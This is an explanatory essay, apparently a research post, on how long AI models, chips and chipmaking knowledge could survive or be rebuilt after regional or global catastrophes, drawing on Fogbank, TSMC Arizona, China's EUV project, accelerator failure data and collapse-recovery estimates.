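To make Fogbank again, the United States had to recover a skill after a long break, which none of the bomb programmes had to do. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some US warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed more Fogbank. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by auditors who work for Congress, almost everyone who knew how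 to make it had retired or left. The NNSA had kept few records, and only a small pilot plant remained.

The NNSA considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". The new factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 staff found that the final batches were faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them by the September deadline. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

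The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. The $92 million figure that circulates online includes the cost of the substitute twice.

The cause was an impurity that a later production step depended on. The original process had left some of it in the material, but the modern process removed more of it. Nobody had recorded this dependence or tested for it. Once the engineers understood the problem, they added the right amount back. The retired workers might not have been able to warn them, because the old process had worked without anyone needing to know why. Survivors who tried to copy a chip factory using slightly different chemicals could run into the same problem at many of its 1,000 steps.

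The eight years usually given for Fogbank's recovery are misleading, because the NNSA spent much of that time planning and building the factory, and it stopped funding work at the pilot plant for a while. GAO notes that the factory's late opening accounts almost exactly for the programme's delay. The first warhead followed about two and a half years after the factory opened. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, concludes that the NNSA only had to give Fogbank some emphasis. That understates the difficulty a little, since the first emergency effort failed, but two and a half years is still short compared with the decades people sometimes imagine. However, Fogbank was only one material, and the country recovering it had the world's largest economy. A chipmaker that had lost a hundred such processes would need a hundred capable teams to recover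 them in the same time.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's move to Arizona shows how quickly people can pass on chipmaking skill when those who have it are alive and willing to travel. The company announced the project in 2020, and TSMC's *YED*, an advertisement for a yield engineer, says the first fab started operating in the last quarter of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* attributes the first fab's one-year delay to labour issues and differences in work culture.

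Some of the other obstacles had little to do with skill. Permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up in Arizona, whereas in Taiwan, a TSMC executive says, the company can get anything it needs within an hour. TSMC arranges its own gas supply in Taiwan but hired an outside company, Linde, to supply gases in Arizona. A failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

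TSMC sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to Arizona on three-year postings to make up for the shortage of experienced staff. TrendForce reports that these postings are now ending and that few local people have manufacturing experience. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, the engineers still in Arizona would be among the most valuable people in the industry. If they had already gone home, the loss to the world would depend on how much they had taught their American colleagues.

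The early results were good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division said that the fab's yield, the share of its chips that worked, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024). Patel and colleagues think this flatters Arizona. Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process, and most of Arizona's early chips were small. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

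yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

With one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre chips work, compared with 45% of eight-square-centimetre chips, which are about the size of a large Nvidia processor. A fab that makes smaller chips can therefore report a much higher yield than another without being better run.

Even so, the transfer worked. Editorji's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* (2026) reports that the site made about $514 million in profit in 2025, its first full year of mass production. TSMC is now repeating the process. According to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), the company planned to start installing equipment in the second fab in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027.

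TSMC had more trouble with an earlier fab, WaferTech in Washington state, which it started in 1996 and needed four years to get running normally. Profit margins there stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on identical products. TSMC seems to have become better at teaching since then, but it has always had help from its original factories. Patel and colleagues say Arizona still relies largely on engineers and suppliers in Asia. They think restoring leading-edge chipmaking would take decades if the world lost it completely. Recovery from a regional loss, which Intel's engineers and the Arizona fab would survive, seems likely to take five to ten years.

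### China's EUV machine

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is closer to what survivors would face, because China is working without the cooperation of ASML, the company that knows how. Export controls have kept ASML from selling any EUV machine to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One of the main difficulties was making optics as precise as those from ZEISS.

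The project had been going for about six years by then, so if these dates are right, China will have taken roughly nine to eleven years to produce its first working chips. ASML took 17 years to develop EUV. Knowing that the machine works and hiring people who have built one seems to save several years, but not most of them. China also has a huge electronics industry and can still buy many components abroad. After a hemispheric loss, Australia or Brazil would have neither advantage, and might have no engineers who had worked on EUV.

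### If everyone in the chip industry vanished

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines an even harder case, in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

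Lee raises this as a reason to doubt that AI systems could soon manage without people. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this tacit knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese engineer's work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply works only if the training happens before the catastrophe and the resulting models survive it. Lee also doubts that companies would gain much from automating fabs further. He suspects that they have already automated most of the routine work and keep the remaining staff largely for unusual problems, such as a machine that breaks down at night. But records of how engineers solved those problems would be useful to human survivors even if no AI had learned from them.

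The problem with the second reply is that chip factories are slow. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to pass through all its steps, so even a brilliant learner could make only about four complete attempts a year, one after another. Running many wafers in parallel and testing single steps in days would help a lot, but it still couldn't learn as fast as it could in software.

"Decades" may be too pessimistic for Lee's scenario. University laboratories would still have people who make simple chips, and factories that make solar panels and screens use some of the same techniques. The chipmaking machines would still store many of their old settings, and survivors could practise on intact equipment, starting with an older, more forgiving process. Perhaps they could make 28-nanometre chips within five to ten years and leading-edge ones within 15 to 20. These are guesses, and they depend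 on the equipment makers' staff surviving. Without them, machines might break down faster than anyone learned to repair them.

### Whether AI would fit in a small book

The knowledge behind AI is much easier to write down. When the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a collapse would probably destroy most of what researchers know about making AI safe, one reader replied that the most important insights about algorithms could fit into "a small book". The reader added that putting them into practice would then take a lot of "grunt work".

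The first half of this claim is clearly right. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has published a program called nanoGPT that can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its two main files, about 300 lines each, would fill a dozen printed pages. Several hundred more pages could hold the later methods, including how to divide the work among thousands of chips and how to refine a model after its initial training.

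But nanoGPT is short because it relies on other people's software. A library called PyTorch does the mathematics, and other programs translate its instructions for the chip. Together these run to millions of lines of code. If survivors had the book but not the software, they would have to write at least a simple version of it themselves. That might take a good team a few years, but programmers already know how to do this sort of work.

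The harder test is how long capable outsiders have needed to match a frontier result, and what they were missing.

- **GPT-3.** OpenAI described this model in a detailed paper in May 2020 but kept the weights. Meta released a model of the same size, OPT-175B, two years later. Meta's researchers also published their logbook. Over about two months of training on 992 accelerators, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and tried different settings. OpenAI's paper had not taught them how to do this.
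- **Reasoning models.** In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through problems at length before it answered. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, but gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as the full version of o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, in January 2025.

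R1 came out only four months after the preview, even though OpenAI had published so little, although DeepSeek may have started work on it earlier. This fits the pattern of the later bomb programmes, which benefited greatly from knowing that a bomb could be built and roughly how. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at command-line work in 2026, so the pattern seems to have continued.

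These teams had thousands of chips, staff with years of experience, and a working model to compare their own with, all of which survivors would lack. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of also training on answers from OpenAI's models. Teams that tried to catch up and failed had less reason to publish, so the successful ones are not a random sample. The small book would therefore be enough to get a good team started, but the team would probably need another year or two of practice to train a large model well.

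Practice also takes much less time and equipment in AI than in chipmaking. Someone with a single accelerator can train a small model overnight, see what went wrong and try again the next day, several hundred times a year. This is probably the main reason outsiders have caught up with AI developers in months or a couple of years, while the people running China's EUV project expect it to take about a decade.

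### How many people know

Nobody has counted the people who hold each kind of knowledge, so the figures in the table are rough estimates. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, and Patel and colleagues say 87% of them work in Taiwan. Adding the relevant staff at Samsung and Intel, and leaving out those who don't work on production, gives perhaps 100,000 people who help to run leading-edge fabs. For AI, if 100 organisations have trained a large language model and each has 100 people who contributed something important, the total is 10,000. The other figures are looser guesses, except the last, which is based on Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems going.

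| Knowledge | People | Mostly in | Left if 99% die at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to train a small neural network | 1 million | Every continent | 10,000 |
| How to train a large language model | 10,000 | The United States and China | 100 |
| How to help run a leading-edge fab | 100,000 | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | 1,000 |
| How to build part of an EUV machine | 20,000 | The Netherlands, Germany, the United States | 200 |
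| Everything else that AI depends on, from mining to power | Tens of millions | Everywhere | Hundreds of thousands |

More people know how to help run a fab than how to train a large language model, but chipmaking knowledge is more fragile because it is divided among more people, who live closer together. Each person in a fab knows a small part of the work, while a few dozen people can between them know everything needed to train a model. If a war killed everyone who works for TSMC in Taiwan, the company would lose about 72,000 staff and have about 11,000 left, some of whom work in older fabs or in sales. The same war would kill very few of the people who can train a language model.

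Losing the Northern Hemisphere would kill or cut off nearly everyone who can build any part of an EUV machine and most of the 10,000 people with experience of large models. But if only 2% of the people in the first row live in southern countries, 20,000 people who understand the basics would remain, many of them in universities where they could teach others.

After a global collapse, the 100 remaining experts on large models would be scattered among 80 million survivors, one for every 800,000 people. They might never meet, and most would be busy finding food. How long recovery took would then matter more than how many experts had survived. If industry took 60 years to return, an engineer who was 30 at the time of the collapse would be 90, and almost no one with first-hand experience would be left to help. An AI researcher could pass on a good deal with a blackboard and an old laptop, but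 an EUV engineer without a working machine could only describe the work, because students would have nothing to practise on.

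## What surviving models and computers could still do

To use AI, survivors would need a saved model, a computer with enough memory, and electricity, but they would not need anyone who knew how to build it. How long they could keep using it would depend on how fast files and chips decay. With enough surviving chips, people could also train new models without a chip factory.

### Running a saved model

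In October 2026 Meta released a model with 816 billion weights that can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. According to the specifications in Apple's *Mac Studio*, each machine weighs 3.6 kilograms and draws at most 480 watts of continuous power, so the pair uses less power than most electric kettles. Running both at full power day and night would take about 23 kilowatt-hours a day, which about 15 ordinary solar panels and a set of batteries could supply in a reasonably sunny place.

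It would also be fast enough to be useful. The computers have to read 42 billion of the weights from memory for each token they produce. At one byte per weight and a memory speed of 1.2 terabytes a second, they could produce at most 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. In a day, the pair could write up to 2,500 replies of about 750 words each, even when answering only one person at a time.

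Other open-weight models vary widely in size. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists two from DeepSeek, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and V4-Flash with 284 billion. At four bits per weight, V4-Flash would take up about 142 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. DeepSeek publishes the V4 weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and share them. Meta's model is available from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so several companies probably keep copies in more than one data centre. Private users also have copies, and Epoch AI points out that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer.

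### How long the files last

A surviving copy is useful only if it is still readable when the power comes back. MacAskill argues that if grids were down for years, almost all unmaintained digital archives would eventually decay, burn or corrode.

| Storage | Typical life without power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | One to several years, sometimes longer | Stored charge leaks away, faster in heat |
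| Hard disk | Decades for the magnetic pattern | Motors, bearings and reading heads seize up |
| Magnetic tape | About 30 years, by manufacturers' estimates | Needs a working tape drive of the right generation |
| Archival film | 500–1,000 years, by design | Needs a scanner and a way to decode the images |

Ordinary hard drives are probably less durable than one reader of MacAskill's argument assumed. The reader thought civilisation would recover in less than a century, soon enough for hard drives, especially rugged ones, to still work. Some drives from the 1980s still start up, but many don't, and MacAskill says that a drive left unused for decades often needs repair in a clean room. The reader was more clearly right that books last for centuries and need no equipment. But model weights are too large to print in books. At 3,000 characters a page, the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would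 fill more than 400 million pages.

The number of copies matters more than the life of a typical drive. If *N* copies exist and each has a chance *s* of staying readable, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

If 1,000 copies of a large model each had a 1% chance of surviving, at least one almost certainly would. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one survived would be 63%. These estimates are too high because they assume that the copies fail independently, whereas drives of the same make in the same hot warehouse tend to fail together. Somebody would also have to find the right drive, and data centres encrypt many of their drives, which can't be read without the key.

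Another reader replied that no single device has to last, because people can copy the data to a new one every few years. A few dozen people with a generator and a box of hard disks could do this. Whether the data survives therefore depends mostly on whether anyone with electricity takes an interest in it in the first ten or twenty years, while most disks and tapes still work. Somebody surely would after a regional or hemispheric loss, but after a global collapse, the people with generators might need them for water pumps and have no idea what was on the disks.

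Film avoids the problem, but nobody is known to have put a current frontier model on it. In 2020 the software site GitHub stored about 21 terabytes of public code on 186 reels of film in an Arctic mine. At that density, Meta's model, stored at one byte per weight, would take eight reels, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes, would take thirteen. The archive probably includes PyTorch, the library that the short training programs depend on, but GitHub took the snapshot before ChatGPT was released and left out most large binary files, the kind that hold weights.

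MacAskill points out that running a saved model requires compatible drivers, an operating system and other software as well as the model's weights, and that many high-end systems check their licences with a distant server before they run. He thinks there is only a very small chance that a later civilisation could simply switch an old AI back on. These requirements are less of a problem for open-weight models, which run in several free programs and on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. Anyone who stored a working computer with the model already installed would avoid most of them.

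The computer would age too, as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. A competent repairer can replace a capacitor, though perhaps not the thousands of parts on a server board. By a common rule of thumb, these capacitors last twice as long for every 10°C they are cooler, so one stored at 20°C would last 16 times as long as one working at 60°C. Spare machines kept in a cool, dry cellar could therefore last much longer than those in use.

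### How fast accelerators fail

Accelerators in data centres run hot and nearly all the time. The best public evidence on how often they fail comes from training logs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists what interrupted Meta's largest training run of that year over 54 days on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their high-bandwidth memory another 72. The annual rate is

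(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

One of the paper's percentages implies 126 faulty GPUs instead of 148, which would make the rate about 8%.

Newer figures from Meta show a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 32% of them. If each server held eight GPUs, as in the Llama 3 cluster, that is a fault rate of roughly 3% per GPU a year. The true rate may be nearer 5%, because some faults Meta recorded under other headings also involved GPUs. Meta had also become quicker to remove faulty chips, which survivors with few spares might not want to do.

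After an interruption, training can sometimes resume on the same chips. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, cites two studies of how often this works. In one, restarting resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In the other, which covered 256 GPUs, it resolved 73%. If those shares applied to chip faults alone, the 9% rate would fall to between 2% and 7%. This is only a rough correction, because the shares also include software failures.

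*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as finding that 2–5% of its AI hardware failed each month, with many cases needing repair by the manufacturer. Compounded over a year, that is 22–46%. The figure includes more than accelerators, but a chip in a broken server can't be used until someone moves it or fixes the server.

If a fraction *f* of a fleet fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces the failures, the share left after *t* years is (1 − f)ᵗ.

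| Annual failure rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (newer Meta data) | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 9% (Llama 3) | 62% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 22% (low end of IBM's range) | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | Almost none |

The figures in the right-hand columns are not very reliable. They are based on the assumption that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, and nobody has run large numbers of modern accelerators for 20 years. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If every chip wore out at about that age, the fleet would be gone within a decade. But the estimate may describe a typical lifetime rather than a limit, since half the chips would last more than seven years at a steady failure rate of 9% a year. Companies also retire many chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, a concern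 survivors would not have.

Newer chips may not be the most durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that H100s suffer memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. *Leto* suggests this may be because H100s have more memory.

Small failures in other parts of a computer could make working chips unusable. Salpekar and colleagues describe a bug in the internal software of some solid-state drives that stopped them from accepting new data. After a catastrophe, the manufacturer might no longer exist to fix such a bug. Old chips may also start to give wrong answers without crashing. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven machines, and its engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause each time.

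### The cost of training again

How many chips training needs depends on how long people are willing to wait. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that took 2.788 million hours of accelerator time. Nearly all of it, 2.664 million hours, went on the initial training. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, so the whole job amounts to about 57 days. The time on any other number of chips is

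days = chip-hours / (24 × number of chips)

The table applies this to other models too. The figures for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and the Swiss model Apertus come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, and the figure for Llama 3.1 comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The last row divides the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations of a recent frontier run by the 400 trillion a second that Meta got from each H100 when it trained Llama 3.

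| Model | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | 9 days | 88 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 12 days | 116 days |
| Apertus-70B | 6 million | 25 days | 250 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 129 days | 3.5 years |
| Recent frontier model | 69 million | 290 days | 8 years |

Electricity would not be a serious obstacle wherever a grid still worked. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling use as much again, 1,000 chips need about 1.4 megawatts and 10,000 need 14. With either number of chips, training DeepSeek-V3 again would use about 4 gigawatt-hours, as much as the Manapouri hydroelectric scheme could deliver in five hours. However, the supply would have to tolerate sudden changes in demand. Meta found that its GPUs could all start or stop work at once, changing power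 demand by tens of megawatts. With 10,000 chips the change would be closer to 7 megawatts, which could still disrupt a small local grid.

A fleet of surviving chips could train many models before it wore out. If chips fail at 9% for each year of use and last indefinitely in storage, 10,000 of them will provide about 106,000 chip-years of work, whether their owners run them all at once or a few at a time. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 318 chip-years, so the fleet could train more than 300 such models, or about 13 at the recent frontier scale. Real chips age in storage, so these are upper limits.

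#### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek's figure covers only the successful run. If trials and failures took another three times as much computing, in line with Ostrovsky's estimates, 1,000 chips would need 15 months in total. Survivors could probably manage with less, since they would know which methods had worked. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the similar total for gpt-oss makes them easier to believe.

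A model like DeepSeek-V3 would also not reason at length before answering, as later models do. Training it to do so need not take much more computing. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the Chinese company MiniMax used about 258,000 chip-hours on the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, which would take about 11 days on 1,000 chips.

The chips would have to be in one place, with fast links between them. In Meta's network, a message between GPUs in different buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one between GPUs in the same rack. A thousand chips scattered over ten countries would therefore be much less useful than a thousand in one hall, and survivors might need to bring them together by truck or ship. The network equipment is fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites data from the Chinese company Alibaba in which about 0.05% of the switches that connect a rack,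 and a similar share of the links to them, failed each month.

Training data could be scarcer than chips. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token, and far fewer people keep a collection like that than keep model weights. A surviving model could write some of this text. Models produced most of the data Meta used to refine Llama 3 after its initial training. But Meta found that training its largest model on its own output didn't help, and could make it worse, until the company began running the model's programs to check them.

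Training a model also takes staff, but a small team could at least keep a cluster of several hundred GPUs running. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model with 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four spare servers to replace any that broke down. The team had hardware trouble almost every week, and each time they restarted from the last saved version. Failures are much more frequent on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes. At the same failure rate per chip, 1,000 GPUs would run for about 30 hours between failures.

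Most survivors with a saved model would have no reason to train a new one from scratch, because they could teach the old one new things with a small fraction of the computing. According to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the developers of SEA-LION used about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt a 70-billion-weight version of Llama to Southeast Asian languages. A hundred chips could do that in about a month.

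### Whether falling costs make new chips unnecessary

AI has become cheaper so quickly that a shrinking stock of chips might still do more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found the price of running a model may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Chips have not become cheaper nearly as fast, so most of the saving must have come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Survivors could keep the smaller models and better software.

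The rate varies widely by task. Another study that *The Price of Progress* cites found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.23-fold fall on a harder set.

Survivors could make up for failing chips with fairly small improvements in efficiency. If 9% of chips fail each year, methods must become about 10% more efficient each year to do the same work with the chips that remain. If 22% fail, the required improvement is 28%. This would have been easy in the recent past. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that DeepSeek-V3 took about one-eleventh of the accelerator time of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and performed as well or better. The paper concludes that better methods could keep raising capabilities even if computing power stopped growing.

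But those methods came from thousands of researchers who had more chips to experiment with every year. A few hundred survivors with an ageing cluster would find new ones more slowly, and the easiest savings may already have been found. Developers also often train cheap models on the outputs of larger ones, so someone has to build the larger ones first. These estimates mostly measure the price of running a model, which can fall without training becoming much cheaper.

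Still, if better methods cut the computing needed for training to a third each year for only two years, a model that now takes 69 million chip-hours would take under eight million, or about a month on 10,000 chips. Anyone who hoped to delay AI by stopping chip production would therefore have to take research into account as well.

### After each level of destruction

Losing East Asia would hardly interrupt the use or training of models. The largest data centre is in Tennessee, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% as much computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If 15 million accelerators of roughly H100 speed remained outside East Asia, a year of their full-time use would provide enough computation for about 1,900 recent frontier training runs. But computing capacity would stop growing. The American firm Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the accelerators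 it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and most of that supply would stop. If new fabs took five to ten years to build, 39–62% of the existing chips would still work by then at the Llama 3 failure rate, and 74–86% at the newer one. Companies would compete fiercely for these chips, but a government that wanted to train a model could take the ones it needed.

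After the loss of the Northern Hemisphere, far fewer chips would be left, and they would have to last much longer. If surviving southern countries had 1% of the 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025, which is a guess, they would have 200,000. If 9% failed each year, about 78,000 would still work after ten years. After 28 years, when the South might be making 90-nanometre chips, about 14,000 would be left, enough to train a model on the scale of today's frontier models in about 200 days. After 42 years, when it might reach 7 nanometres, about 3,800 would be left, still enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in a month. So the South might never completely lose the ability to train large models. This assumes a constant failure rate for four decades, which is doubtful, but storing most of the chips and running the rest would help. People could also get more use from old chips by running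 saved models on them and training new ones only with good reason.

If a pandemic caused a global collapse, the hardware would still be intact, with about one accelerator for every four survivors, but hardly anyone would have the electricity or time to run it. In the first years, a household with solar panels and the right pair of desktop computers could still ask a capable model how to treat an infection or repair a pump. One of MacAskill's readers suggested that survivors could also ask the model how to preserve its own weights, and so keep it usable for much longer than they could on their own. This would work as long as someone had a computer to spare.

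Training would have to wait for a reliable power supply and a team of engineers. If that took 50 years, the chips would have sat in abandoned, leaking buildings, and nobody can say how many would still work. But if even one in 10,000 of the original 20 million did, there would be 2,000, almost as many as DeepSeek used. Finding them, bringing them together and rebuilding the rest of the data centre around them would be the difficult part. If a war had burned the data centres, fewer chips would be left.

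## Whether and how fast industry returns after a collapse

Survivors with old chips and saved models could put off rebuilding industry, but not forever. If a catastrophe had destroyed industry everywhere, they would have to start again with food, iron and electricity. "Recovery" could mean that people survive, that industry returns, or that the technology of the 2020s returns. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats stages like these as separate states, with a probability that a society moves from one to the next. This is useful because a confident estimate for one stage is little help in estimating the others; humans, for example, survived for some 300,000 years before anyone built a steam engine.

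### Whether people would survive

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, estimated the chance that each of three catastrophes would cause human extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
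| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, even worse cooling | Fairly unlikely |

If half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged, she expects that power, water and industrial farming would keep working in at least some places. If they failed everywhere, the food left in shops and warehouses could keep a shrinking number of people alive for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, so even if half of them died and only a tenth of the survivors could carry on, at least 50 million would still know how to feed themselves.

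The Franklin Expedition is some evidence against this optimism. More than 100 well-equipped explorers died in an Arctic region where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years, because the explorers didn't know how to live there. But subsistence farmers already know their own land.

The 90% case adds a nuclear winter or something similar. Rodriguez thinks that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people could live on stored food, fish and whatever they could grow in the cold until ordinary farming became possible again, which would take a decade at most.

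For even higher death tolls, her argument relies on survivors living in many separate groups. If *N* people survive in groups of *g*, and each group has a chance *f* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is

f^(N/g)

If eight million people survive in groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about one in 3,000. With 800,000 survivors, it would be 45%. But she thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups of this size. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a worldwide famine or disease would threaten many of them at once.

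A population needs only about 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Small groups would still have to find one another, and they might avoid strangers for fear of infection. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A global collapse that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, a thousand times the higher figure.

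### An estimate of 100 to 33,000 years

Survivors might avoid extinction but never industrialise again. In a separate draft, Rodriguez estimated how long industry would take to return if survivors had also lost farming and lived by hunting and gathering.

She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict, since industry began only once, in 18th-century Britain. Ancient Rome had busy markets and growing coal production, and Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. Historians disagree about whether these societies failed to industrialize because they were unlucky or because they lacked something rare.

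Rodriguez therefore modelled industrialisation as an event with the same small chance of happening each year. The chance that it has happened within *t* years of the return of farming is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average wait. Her best case has an average wait of 10,000 years, which gives a 5% chance of industry within about 500 years and a 95% chance within about 30,000. Her pessimistic case supposes that Britain was lucky, and that only one in ten repeats of history would have produced an industrial revolution so soon. The average wait is then about 90,000 years.

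She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would progress than people did the first time.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but plenty of leftover metal and machines | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Books and remembered knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5–10 times |
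| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |

The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90, so she concluded that recovery would be roughly 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one.

The result depends mostly on surviving institutions and values, the least certain factor in the estimate. Without that factor, the best case becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. The ranges also leave out luck. In the best case, an unlucky civilisation that would have needed 30,000 years the first time would still need 11,000 if it progressed 2.7 times faster.

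She gets her odds of recovery, 97% to 99.99%, by comparing these times with the risk of natural extinction. The human genus has survived so long that this risk is probably below one in 870,000 a year, which adds up to only a few per cent over 33,000 years. The shorter record of our own species supports a much weaker limit of one in 14,000 a year. At that rate, her odds fall to 81–99% in the best case and 32–93% in the pessimistic one. The true risk is probably well below both limits, so the higher odds are more believable. But the calculation assumes that industry will return if people survive long enough, so it can't rule out that they would be stuck without it permanently.

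Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she warned that it was outdated and that parts were probably substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because climate change might, for hundreds of thousands of years, make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. The *End Notes* to MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* are more reassuring about farming. According to the notes, the lethal limit for major crops is 40 to 50°C, and North America, Europe and China would stay below it even with 15°C of warming. Crops can fail well below lethal temperatures, but farming would probably remain possible somewhere.

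### Why other estimates differ

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country would take about 5,000 years. He adds up three stages:

- **About 2,000 years to establish farming.** This is roughly how long it took in the Near East. Early populations usually recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, though the longest recovery took 2,000.
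- **About 2,500 years to reach a complex pre-industrial society.** This is the typical time in 23 regional histories.
- **About 500 years to industrialise.** In the countries that industrialised first, the share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500. Jehn found no study of this stage, so this is his own reading of the data.

His full range is 3,400 to 8,500 years, assuming favourable conditions. He is fairly confident that people would regain pre-industrial technology within a few thousand years, but much less sure that they would get further.

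MacAskill thinks the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95% even if 99.9% of people died. He doesn't say how long this would take, so his estimate is compatible with Jehn's 5,000 years. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, is far more optimistic about speed and expects a full recovery from most collapses within decades or a couple of centuries.

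| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
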